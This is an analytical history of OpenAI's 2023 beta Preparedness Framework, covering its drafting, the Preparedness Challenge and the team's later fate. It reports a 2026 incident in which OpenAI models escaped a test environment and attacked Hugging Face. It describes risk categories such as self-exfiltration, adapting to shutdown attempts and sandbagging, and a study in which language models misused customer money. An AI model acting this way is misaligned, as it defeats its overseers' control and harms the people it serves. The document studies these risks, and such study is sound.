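# Origins of OpenAI's Beta Preparedness Framework, October to December 2023

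## OpenAI's safety commitments and structure before October 2023

On 18 December 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* ("the beta"), a 27-page document on how it would measure catastrophic risk from its own AI models and when it would hold a model back. The beta has three parts. The part on risk categories covers cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, with a scale from low to critical for each. The scorecard shows a model's risk levels with and without safeguards. Under the governance part, OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only models that scored high or lower. The chief executive would make these decisions, and the board of directors could overrule them.

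In a footnote, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could kill or severely harm "many individuals" or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, including existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. The definition gives a rough figure for economic damage but none for the number of people harmed, so "many" could mean a hundred or a hundred thousand. OpenAI partly fixed this in its revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which changed the term to "severe harm" and defined it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or, as before, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Bias, hallucination and everyday misuse fall below both thresholds, and OpenAI left them to its other safety work.

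OpenAI also called the beta a "living document", partly out of candour about the science. It described its own thresholds from medium to critical as speculative and expected research to move them. But the phrase also meant that OpenAI could rewrite its own limits through the same internal process it would use to apply them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 revision, repeated the label. In 2026, when OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match new legal requirements in California and the European Union, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

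### The terms behind the framework

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable AI models of its day. OpenAI used the term more narrowly in autumn 2023, when it announced the Preparedness team that would maintain the framework. It defined frontier models as ones that "will exceed the capabilities" of the most advanced existing systems, so its concern was mostly with models that nobody had built yet.

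A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, even if it doesn't usually do it for customers. Before releasing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI (2023) reported in its safety submission to the UK AI Safety Summit that early versions were ineffective at this. The experiments were preliminary, and ARC concluded only that GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to replicate autonomously.

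Red teaming is more adversarial, with people playing the attacker and trying to get something harmful out of the model. Red teamers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions about CBRN weapons and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon, but that the model made public, hard-to-find information quicker to collect and easier for non-experts to understand. Outside cybersecurity experts found less to worry about. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window, but it was poor at turning them into working attacks.

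Those are real measurements, but the submission contains no threshold for how many hours saved would have been too many. Without such a threshold, a test can inform a decision about releasing a model but is not enough to determine it.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk. The most familiar kind is training a model to refuse malicious requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 after the cybersecurity tests. In the beta, OpenAI separated deployment mitigations, which make a model safer to use, from containment measures, which make it safer to possess. Deployment mitigations include refusals, removing dangerous material from the training data, and restricting use to trusted users. Containment measures mostly limit who inside the company can access the model and the know-how behind it.

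Containment matters because someone who steals a model can undo much of the developer's other safety work. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are in effect the model. Someone with a copy can run it on other machines, out of the developer's sight, and train away its refusals. Exfiltration is the removal of weights from the developer's systems, whether outsiders steal them or the model copies itself out. In 2023, OpenAI let customers use its strongest models only through its own services and an API, which passes requests to a model on a server the customer does not control. Outside OpenAI, only Microsoft had the weights.

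### A nonprofit board, a capped company and Microsoft

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had put billions of dollars into a company with an unusual structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and keep the mission first. They created a "capped-profit" subsidiary instead, as OpenAI (2019) explained that March. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

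The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of mission, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

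On paper, OpenAI's board had no duty to maximize profit and could stop a product that investors wanted. Nobody had yet seen whether such an order would hold against billions of dollars of outside investment. In November 2023, days after the board fired chief executive Sam Altman, Fortune (2023) suggested that OpenAI's commercial success might undo this structure. In the beta framework, published a month later, OpenAI still described the board as its "ultimate governing body", a position that rested on the 2019 arrangement.

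Microsoft had one formal say over safety, through a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first model to meet that threshold. The board did not decide whether OpenAI should train a model of a given size or capability, and dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a partly trained model's weights, were outside its main role. OpenAI told the UK summit that lessons from the GPT-4 review would inform the Preparedness Framework, but did not say what they were.

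OpenAI removed the caps in a restructuring it announced on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. OpenAI's *Our structure* put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent when the deal closed.

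### Iterative deployment

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a public document on the model's behaviour, its risks and the tests behind the release. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), posted on 5 April, OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months on safety work between the end of training and the release. It also argued there for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system cautiously to a slowly widening group, through services the developer can monitor. OpenAI reasoned that laboratory testing is limited because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. Gradual release would let the developer fix problems as they appear and apply the lessons to the next model, while giving society time to adjust.

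*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), given to a US Senate forum in December 2023, describes iterative deployment as "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems", which lets the company learn from the risk and misuse it observes.

This is a sensible way to deal with harms that start small. If people use a chatbot to write scam emails, the company can notice and adjust. It is a much worse way to learn whether a model can help someone start an epidemic, because the first evidence might be the epidemic itself. OpenAI seems to have recognized this problem in the beta, where it called for "proactive" decisions and explained in a footnote that this meant aiming to develop the science before it was first needed.

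Iterative deployment also rests on an assumption about the pace of progress. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* ties it to a "continuous" view of AI development, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. That works only if the two systems are similar enough. Yet OpenAI told the UK summit in October 2023 that capability could rise dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. That possibility doesn't strictly contradict the continuous view, but it is a reason to test before release and not rely too heavily on lessons from the previous release.

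### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI also joined other leading AI developers in making voluntary commitments to the White House. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight, on subjects from watermarks to climate research. The companies meant to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. OpenAI treated DALL-E 3, the image generator it released that autumn, as its first major release under the commitments.

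The word "catastrophic" appears nowhere in the text, but several of the promises bear on catastrophic risk:

- Companies would have insiders and outsiders red-team their models before major public releases. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, to the use of tools and control of physical systems, and to whether a model could make copies of itself.
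- They would protect unreleased weights as core intellectual property. That meant access only for staff whose jobs required it, a programme to detect insider threats, and secure storage.
- They would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
- They would publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of dangerous-capability tests so far as they could responsibly disclose them.

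Most of the beta's risk categories have a precedent in the July red-teaming list. The list includes cyberattacks, all of CBRN except nuclear weapons, and self-replication, which the beta placed under model autonomy. Persuasion is the exception, since the list's item on societal risks gives bias and discrimination as its examples.

The commitments do not link test results to decisions. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the text does not explain how red-teaming results should affect deployment. A company could find something alarming, launch without telling any senior executive, publish a report afterwards and arguably still have met the commitments.

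OpenAI described the beta as "one more way" of meeting the July commitments, and Mądry had used the same phrase at the Senate forum twelve days earlier. The description is fair for testing and for the security of model weights, where the beta goes further by requiring stronger security as the level of danger rises. But the July commitments included no rules against deploying or developing a model above a given risk level, so those parts of the beta were new. The beta adds little on public reporting because it does not commit OpenAI to publishing the scorecard. OpenAI later published its findings under the framework with major releases, including GPT-4o and o1.

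### The submission for the UK summit

The British government asked for less than the White House. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to what a good company safety policy might contain, and left each company to judge which practices applied to it. It did not require a test for catastrophic risk or set a level at which a company had to stop.

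Much of what OpenAI volunteered in its submission of 26 October 2023 was a progress report on the July commitments. The company described its red teaming and its new system cards. It also described a working group in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that was to let developers warn one another in confidence about dangerous capabilities. It repeated its pledge, one of the few with a number, to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to Superalignment, a team working on how to keep AI systems much smarter than people in line with human intentions.

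The new promise was the Preparedness Framework, a policy OpenAI said it was developing. It would include rigorous capability evaluations, a governance structure for oversight throughout development, and "a spectrum of actions" to protect against catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI planned to track risks from cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, which is close to the beta's final list, but it gave no thresholds or date. It continued to treat the framework as part of its response to the summits. Its progress report for the Paris summit of February 2025 opened the section on frontier risk with the framework (OpenAI, 2025).

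In September 2023, before OpenAI published its beta framework, ARC Evals (the testing arm of ARC, which later became METR) and the AI developer Anthropic each published work on responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged these policies in the beta but avoided the name because, as it told the UK summit, capabilities can jump without an increase in scale. Stein-Perlman (2023) still called the beta a responsible scaling policy in *OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong published the day the beta appeared.

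## The founding of the Preparedness team and the drafting of the framework

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team on 26 October 2023 and put the same date on its submission to the UK summit. The team would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, red-team them internally and forecast what later models might be able to do. Its work would cover models from those OpenAI expected to build next up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

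In the announcement, OpenAI said that managing catastrophic risk would require answering three questions: how dangerous frontier models are when people misuse them, now and in the future; how a developer can build a sound system for monitoring, predicting and guarding against dangerous capabilities; and what someone who stole a frontier model's weights could do with them. The first and third questions concern malicious people. The public challenge OpenAI launched in the same post was likewise about preventing "catastrophic misuse".

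The team's four risk areas fit that picture less well. Individualized persuasion, cybersecurity and CBRN threats are all things a malicious person might want help with. The fourth area, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), is a model's ability to copy itself to other machines, find the money or computing power to keep running, and adjust when circumstances change. A criminal could release such a model on purpose, but it might also escape without a criminal's involvement.

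The team also had to write what OpenAI called a Risk-Informed Development Policy. OpenAI promised that this policy would have much the same contents as the one in its UK submission. OpenAI published the policy in December as the Preparedness Framework.

It isn't clear when the name changed. The Decoder, a technology news site, used the older name in its report on the announcement, so the October post must have had that wording from the start. But in an archived copy of the UK submission, dated the same day, OpenAI calls the policy a Preparedness Framework. Either the company was using both names at once or it edited the submission later. It did edit the October post, adding the winners of the challenge and a mention of the Preparedness Framework, but it left the old name further up the page.

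Aleksander Mądry, the head of the new team, was a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he directed a centre for deployable machine learning. He had joined OpenAI earlier in 2023. According to IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, he was hiring computer scientists, policy people and national security experts from outside AI, and had begun talks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that oversees nuclear technology. He wanted recruits who would look at a set of rules and ask how to be "most ingenious in my evilness".

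Few of the early recruits are on record. In a talk that December, Mądry named "Todor and Kevin" as members of his team and thanked Kevin for its mascot, a bear drawn by DALL-E 3. They are almost certainly Todor Markov and Kevin Liu, who co-wrote an early study under the framework with Tejal Patwardhan, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis of "Building an early warning system"*. That study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), found that GPT-4 gave biology experts and students at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

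### Three safety teams

In the same talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, dated 9 December, Mądry (2023) explained how his team fitted in with OpenAI's two existing safety teams. He described safety as a spectrum. At one end, the Safety Systems team dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, and at the other, Superalignment dealt with bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness dealt with what was left, "bad people doing bad things with AI".

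Taken literally, this gives Safety Systems and Preparedness nearly the same job, since someone who gets ChatGPT to help with a cyberattack is both exploiting OpenAI's system and doing a bad thing with AI. Mądry made the difference clearer by adding that his team would study how the things bad actors can do with AI change over time. Reporters distinguished the teams in about the same way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* describes Safety Systems as looking after current products such as GPT-4, and Superalignment as working on extremely powerful systems that may exist one day. IBJ put Preparedness between them. So the teams divided the work largely by time, with Preparedness responsible for models that were close but not yet on sale.

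The beta framework also covered dangers that don't require a malicious user. Its description of model autonomy began with malicious users, who could run large-scale misuse that adapts and evades attempts to shut it down, but then called autonomy a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement and acquiring resources. At the critical level, OpenAI worried that a model might adapt to people trying to turn it off, or that one able to do AI research alone could set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. These dangers belong at the end of the spectrum that Mądry had assigned to Superalignment, yet a few minutes later he named model autonomy as one of his own team's categories.

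OpenAI also wanted reliable evidence that a model with critical capabilities was aligned well enough not to start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. Superalignment was devoted entirely to aligning models with human intentions.

The division makes more sense as a split between measuring risk and reducing it. Under the beta, Preparedness would measure and forecast risk in all four categories, then call on other teams, including Safety Systems, Security and Superalignment, for mitigations. If a model looked capable of copying itself out of the company, Preparedness would determine whether it could, Security would work on stopping it, and Superalignment would work on making sure it never tried. The arrangement is reasonable, but it gave Preparedness a much larger job than Mądry's summary suggests.

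### From October to December

Mądry told Bloomberg in December that he and his team had worked out the details over the previous couple of months, with feedback from others at OpenAI. OpenAI published the framework on 18 December, so the detailed work would have started in mid or late October, around the time of the announcement. The outline was at least as old, since OpenAI had already named the four risk areas and the main parts of the document in the October post.

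Mądry, who led the team, was among a small group of OpenAI leaders who quit when the board fired Altman in November, IBJ reported. He returned when Altman did, five days later.

On 6 December Mądry submitted his statement to the Senate forum. He wrote that OpenAI was "currently developing" the framework, but the text was clearly well along. He listed five elements: tracking risk through evaluations, looking for unknown unknowns, setting safety baselines, giving the Preparedness team the technical work, and creating an advisory body. The beta opens with the same five, in the same order and often in nearly the same words. The Senate statement omits most of the specifics. Mądry wrote that thresholds would trigger changes to security, development and deployment, but he did not say what the thresholds were, and he mentioned neither a scorecard nor risk levels before and after mitigation. A two-page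 statement would probably have left these out anyway, so their absence doesn't show that OpenAI was still undecided.

On 9 December Mądry told his audience that OpenAI was putting "finishing touches" to the document and hoped to publish it fairly soon. He mentioned baselines for stopping deployment or development, a fast track for urgent risks, safety drills and audits, all of which are in the beta. He also said the whole company had helped shape the governance section. OpenAI published the beta nine days later.

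| | October post | Senate statement, 6 December | Talk, 9 December | Beta, 18 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the document | Risk-Informed Development Policy | Preparedness Framework | Preparedness Framework | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| Persuasion | Individualized persuasion | Individualized persuasion | Individual persuasion | Persuasion |
| Autonomy | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Model autonomy | Model autonomy | Model autonomy |
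| When to hold back | "A spectrum of protective actions" | Thresholds, with no levels given | Baselines for stopping, with no levels given | Medium or below to deploy, high or below to develop further |
| Advisers | "A governance structure" | An internal advisory body | A safety advisory group | The Safety Advisory Group |

The change from "autonomous replication and adaptation" to "model autonomy" widened the category. In the beta, model autonomy covered AI research and development as well as replication and adaptation. A model that could do AI research entirely by itself would therefore reach the critical level even if it could not copy itself. OpenAI does not seem to have explained the change publicly. It may have been less sudden than the dates suggest, because OpenAI used both "autonomy" and the longer phrase in the archived UK submission.

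The category called "individualized persuasion" in the talk became "persuasion" in the beta. "Individualized" suggests a model that tailors its argument to one person, but the published category also covers material that is the same for every reader, such as a newspaper opinion piece.

When an audience member at the talk asked about reporting, Mądry described monthly internal reports and said that OpenAI also planned to make at least some versions of them public, with some care about sensitive capabilities. In the beta, OpenAI kept the monthly reports and promised to make them visible to the board and inside the company, but it did not promise a public version.

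Mądry also told Bloomberg that the guidelines formalized many processes OpenAI had already followed when evaluating models it had released. The red teaming of GPT-4 and the joint review with Microsoft support his claim about testing. However, OpenAI presented the beta's three safety baselines, which included the rules for holding a model back, as an addition to its existing processes, and it had no experience applying them when it published the document.

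It also had little science to base them on. Mądry conceded in his talk that there was "not that much science in this space yet". He said elaborate scenarios were useful for widening the search, but the team still had to be able to say whether a risk was real, and it had to be especially sure of its evidence when it said that one was not real yet. That stricter standard is right, because a false reassurance could do far more harm than the delay a false alarm causes OpenAI.

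### The team after 2023

Mądry publicly led the team for less than nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI told staff that he was moving to a different role in research, Palazzolo reported for The Information in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that he would work on AI reasoning and that the move came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman.

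OpenAI presented Mądry's reassignment as a kind of promotion. Altman wrote that Mądry was working on a "very important research project", and a spokesperson told Reuters (2024) that he would have a bigger role in the research organization. Two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over Preparedness, which Altman publicly described as "part of unifying our safety work" (quoted in Verdict). The change meant that, seven months after the framework's publication, its main author had left the team that maintained it.

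In its update for the February 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI still described Preparedness as a separate team, responsible for identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and possible catastrophic risks. OpenAI no longer listed Superalignment, and said that "safety and alignment research teams" worked on making AI follow human intent.

Candela did not stay long either. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare uses of AI. A spokesperson said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness at a salary of $550,000, and Altman warned that the job would be "stressful" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*).

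OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as head of preparedness. Altman announced the hire on 3 February 2026 and wrote that OpenAI would be working with "extremely powerful models soon". VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reproduces his post. In a bleaker post, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Scandinaro wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of how little time there was to do the work.

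About six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI described this as part of a "streamlining" process, according to Dent's (2026) summary of the report for Engadget on 17 August, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and that Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

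An OpenAI spokesperson then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW added the denial to its article on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article.

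In both accounts, subject specialists do the work and nobody holds Scandinaro's old job. The accounts differ on whether those specialists are still a team. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle that, since people who report to the same executive may not work together. The statement also resembles what the company had said in April 2025, so the single team Mądry set up may have been splitting up, on and off, for more than a year.

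The timing of the reported break-up looked bad because it came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of that model's cyber capabilities. As TNW fairly points out, the sequence does not prove a connection, and the August slowdown shows that somebody at OpenAI could still hold a model back.

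There is a decent argument for spreading the work across teams. Specialists who sit with the engineers can see problems early, whereas a central team may write warnings that nobody acts on. But those specialists may then be judging models that their own teams want to ship. OpenAI also wrote in the beta that its risk categories were likely to interact, which is a reason to keep one team. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and acting alone could be more dangerous than either score suggests, and separate specialists in cyber and self-improvement could each miss the combined risk.

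## The Preparedness Challenge and the search for overlooked risks

OpenAI acknowledged in the beta framework that its four risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". It called the missing risks "unknown unknowns" and had two ways of looking for them: a standing internal process and a one-off public competition called the Preparedness Challenge.

The list covered more risks than its four headings suggest. OpenAI described the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires", meaning capabilities that would have to appear before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. On that logic, it didn't need to list every disaster. Someone who wanted to black out a city with AI would probably need a model that was good at hacking or at deceiving the grid's staff. Tests for cybersecurity and persuasion should find such a model even if nobody had thought about blackouts. The approach fails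 if a model can help cause a catastrophe without being especially good at anything on the list, and only an overlooked scenario of that kind is an unknown unknown in this sense.

The Preparedness team was responsible for watching for overlooked risks, mainly by following new research and the misuse OpenAI observed in its own products. If it found one, it would use its monthly report to argue for a new risk category. Other teams could also propose changes to the framework. Each proposal had to include the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it. It then went to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advised OpenAI's leadership. The group's chair would pass it to the chief executive for a decision, with suggested next steps. If a severe risk was developing quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the group to act faster.

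OpenAI would also have to define low, medium, high and critical risk for any new category. This is difficult because the levels describe what a model can do, while people usually think of new risks as things that might happen, such as AI causing a financial crisis. To track that risk, someone would have to specify what a medium-risk model can do that a low-risk one can't, then design a test that tells them apart. OpenAI did not say in the beta how much evidence would justify a new category, and it gave people outside the company no formal way to propose one.

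### The terms of the challenge

OpenAI opened the challenge in the October post that announced the Preparedness team. It had used outsiders before, mostly to examine particular models, as in the red teaming of GPT-4. It had also invited experts in various fields to join a Red Teaming Network. People could enter the challenge with ideas they had not tested.

The entry form, OpenAI's *Preparedness Challenge*, asked entrants to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to four OpenAI systems: Whisper (speech transcription), Voice (text-to-speech), GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images) and DALL·E 3 (image generation). They had to come up with "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse", which could fall within one of the team's announced risk areas or outside them. In the one example OpenAI gave, an attacker uses GPT-4, Whisper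 and Voice to trick workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware that shuts down the power grid.

OpenAI wanted misuses that were both "unique" and "probable", which are hard to combine. If a misuse is probable, many people have likely thought of it already, and if nobody has thought of it, there is unlikely to be much evidence that it is probable. OpenAI was right to want both, since a testing team can't use an idea that is merely strange. But such misuses are rare, and entrants had little room to make the case for one. They could give answers of up to 20 and 100 words and link to a PDF of at most three pages.

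The next part of the form began "Now, imagine you have joined the Preparedness team" and allowed answers of up to 300 and 150 words. It looks a lot like a job application, and OpenAI said the challenge was partly meant to "build the team" and that it would look for candidates among the top contenders. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the team was advertising for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer, and both jobs included identifying emerging risks. A competition in thinking up misuse is a sensible way to find such people. OpenAI's later post on the results does not mention any hires.

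OpenAI offered $25,000 in API credits, which pay for use of its models, to each of up to ten top entries. The credits presumably appealed most to people who already built things with those models. OpenAI also said it would publish novel ideas and entries.

OpenAI accepted entries to the challenge on a rolling basis until 31 December 2023, thirteen days after it published the beta framework. This timing limits how much the challenge can have shaped the first version. OpenAI named the four risk areas in the post that opened the challenge and published the levels for each before the challenge closed. The drafters might have read some early entries, but they could not have seen them all.

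### The winning entries

OpenAI later added the results to the October post. It had received hundreds of submissions in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. The criteria did not include probability, although the entry form had asked for it. In the results, OpenAI described the aim as finding risks that were unique "but still plausible", and plausibility is an easier standard to meet than probability. The graders may have considered probability under technical rigour, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

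The best entries included proofs of concept and showed what the attacker gained over someone working without AI tools. That comparison is important because a chatbot can help with many crimes that are easy without one, and a developer learns very little about its model from risks of that kind.

OpenAI announced ten winners and listed nine, with a one-line description of each. One theme was obstructing people's access to medical care, and another was interfering with a patient's dosage. Three involved information: picking out private details that people discuss or release in public, reverse-engineering classified or sensitive material, and finding targets for blackmail and scams. One winner wrote about ransomware, which disables victims' computers until they pay, and another about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. The other two themes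 were plane crashes caused by radio interference and a financial crisis in a strategically important country.

Most of these are new scenarios for the existing tripwires. Ransomware is a cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had already mentioned scams under persuasion. Prompt injection is a way of getting a dangerous answer out of a model, so its severity depends on what the model knows. The beta gives "targeted distillation of confidential information" as an example of help that a model at the low cybersecurity level might provide, so OpenAI may have considered something close to the winning idea about sensitive material and decided it was not yet much of a problem. The medical and aviation themes are further from the list, but an attacker would probably still have to break into a system or deceive somebody. Tampering with patients' dosages would also have to happen across a great many hospitals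 to count as a catastrophe.

The financial crisis is the best candidate for a real gap. It could easily do enough economic damage to meet OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk, even if nobody died, and causing it might not take an exceptionally capable model. A large amount of mediocre false news, released at a bad moment, could conceivably be enough, and a model that writes mediocre news would not score high on persuasion.

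Claudia Biancotti wrote that entry. She is a director at the Bank of Italy who works on cryptoassets, AI safety and cybersecurity, according to ProMarket's *Claudia Biancotti*. She does not appear to have published an account of the entry. *Chat Bankman-Fried?* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2025) is her closest published work, and describes an experiment modelled on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The researchers told several language models to act as the chief executive of a fictional firm that trades seashells for its customers, then tested whether each model would take the customers' money to pay the firm's debts.

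Only a minority of the models behaved ethically when the prompt contained no explicit constraint. Most were more willing to misuse the money when the prompt included the prospect of large profits and less willing when it described punitive regulation. Oddly, mentioning internal audits made most models less careful. Biancotti and colleagues suggest the models may have expected the auditors to look at profits and not at legality.

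The experiment can't replace the missing entry, because it is about a model that commits fraud at one firm, while the challenge was about a person who uses a model to cause a disaster. It does give some idea of what a test for financial misconduct could look like, though the paper warns that such simulations are costly and slow and that their results may not generalize.

Chris Cundy, who won with the entry on private information, now works at the research organization FAR.AI, where he studies how to detect and avoid misaligned behaviour in AI models. His biography there, *Chris Cundy*, mentions the win but does not describe the entry.

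OpenAI had promised to publish novel entries, but it published only nine short phrases. Caution may explain that, and it would be a good reason, because publishing a detailed plan for crashing aircraft would be dangerous. But with so little detail, people outside OpenAI can't judge whether the winning ideas were rigorous or new.

### Why so many entrants chose persuasion

Roughly 70 percent of entrants stressed that the models could make malicious people more persuasive, according to the only statistic in OpenAI's results. They wrote about online radicalization, polarization and political influence. OpenAI added that it was studying how AI affects persuasion and would share more soon.

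The 70 percent figure does not show that informed people considered persuasion the most likely catastrophe. The entrants chose themselves, and OpenAI published nothing about who they were. The question was also leading. Two of the four systems in the scenario, Voice and DALL·E 3, produce speech and pictures, which are obvious materials for a fake recording or a propaganda campaign. OpenAI's only example was about deceiving workers, and in the beta framework it counted social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) as a form of persuasion. The figure would surely have been different if the scenario had included a model that could run laboratory equipment and the example had been about a virus.

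None of the nine published winning themes is explicitly about radicalization, polarization or political influence, the topic that dominated the entries, although some of the full winning entries may have involved persuasion. The likely reason is that OpenAI graded for uniqueness, and an idea that most entrants share can't be very unusual. The 70 percent figure reflects which danger came most readily to people's minds in late 2023 when OpenAI gave them this particular scenario. That has some value for a company trying to understand public concern, but it is close to the opposite of finding overlooked risks.

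Entrants had to imagine themselves as malicious actors, so the scenario also excluded accidents and models that copy themselves or deceive their developers without a criminal's help. The challenge used tools OpenAI already had, while the Preparedness team was mainly concerned with models that did not exist yet. A public competition probably has to use familiar tools to keep entrants from speculating freely about future ones, but this meant the challenge was bound to turn up mostly near-term crimes.

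### Effects on the framework

OpenAI said the exercise "helped us surface new types of risk" and would improve its testing and mitigation. It did not name any new type of risk, or any test it added or changed because of an entry. OpenAI was already interested in persuasion before it had the results. The beta, published while the challenge was still open, included a sample scorecard with tests of political articles, long conversations about politics, and phishing emails.

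The list of tracked risks did not visibly change either. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, written for the US standards agency, listed the same four areas, called them "initial", and repeated the company's commitment to stay alert for unknown unknowns. Its example of the company's work was the GPT-4 study on biological threats, which falls under a category that was on the list from the beginning.

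In April 2025, OpenAI cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion, the most popular subject among entrants, from the framework. It also created "Research Categories" for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. These were long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. None of them matches a winning theme. All but the last concern things a model might do by itself, which the challenge's scenario had excluded.

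The new tier did fix one weakness of the beta by giving OpenAI a place for risks that it took seriously but could not yet measure. OpenAI also dropped the old "unknown unknowns" heading. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the removal, saying the heading "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it".

The criticism is a little harsh, because it makes sense to look for dangers outside the list even if it doesn't make sense to give them a row and a grade on the scorecard, and OpenAI counted the challenge as part of that search. But the criticism fits the formal process fairly well. There is no public sign that anyone took a proposal for a new category through the Safety Advisory Group while the beta was in force. OpenAI could have considered and rejected one privately, since it had promised to share such decisions only with its board and staff.

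OpenAI returned to open competitions in August 2025 with a Red-Teaming Challenge for two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, put the prize pool for previously unidentified vulnerabilities at $500,000, twice the maximum value of the 2023 prizes. The search was narrower than in 2023, since it sought flaws in particular models rather than new kinds of catastrophe, but entrants could run the models themselves and others could reproduce their findings.

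## The four-level risk scale and its use for cybersecurity and CBRN threats

OpenAI did not publish the scenarios from which it derived its four "tripwires" or explain how it decided that these were the smallest sufficient set, so outsiders can check the list only by looking for exceptions. OpenAI wrote in the beta that it had also grouped some risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the set compact. That is probably why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats share a category, even though growing a pathogen and building a nuclear bomb require very different skills and materials.

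### Separate grades for each category

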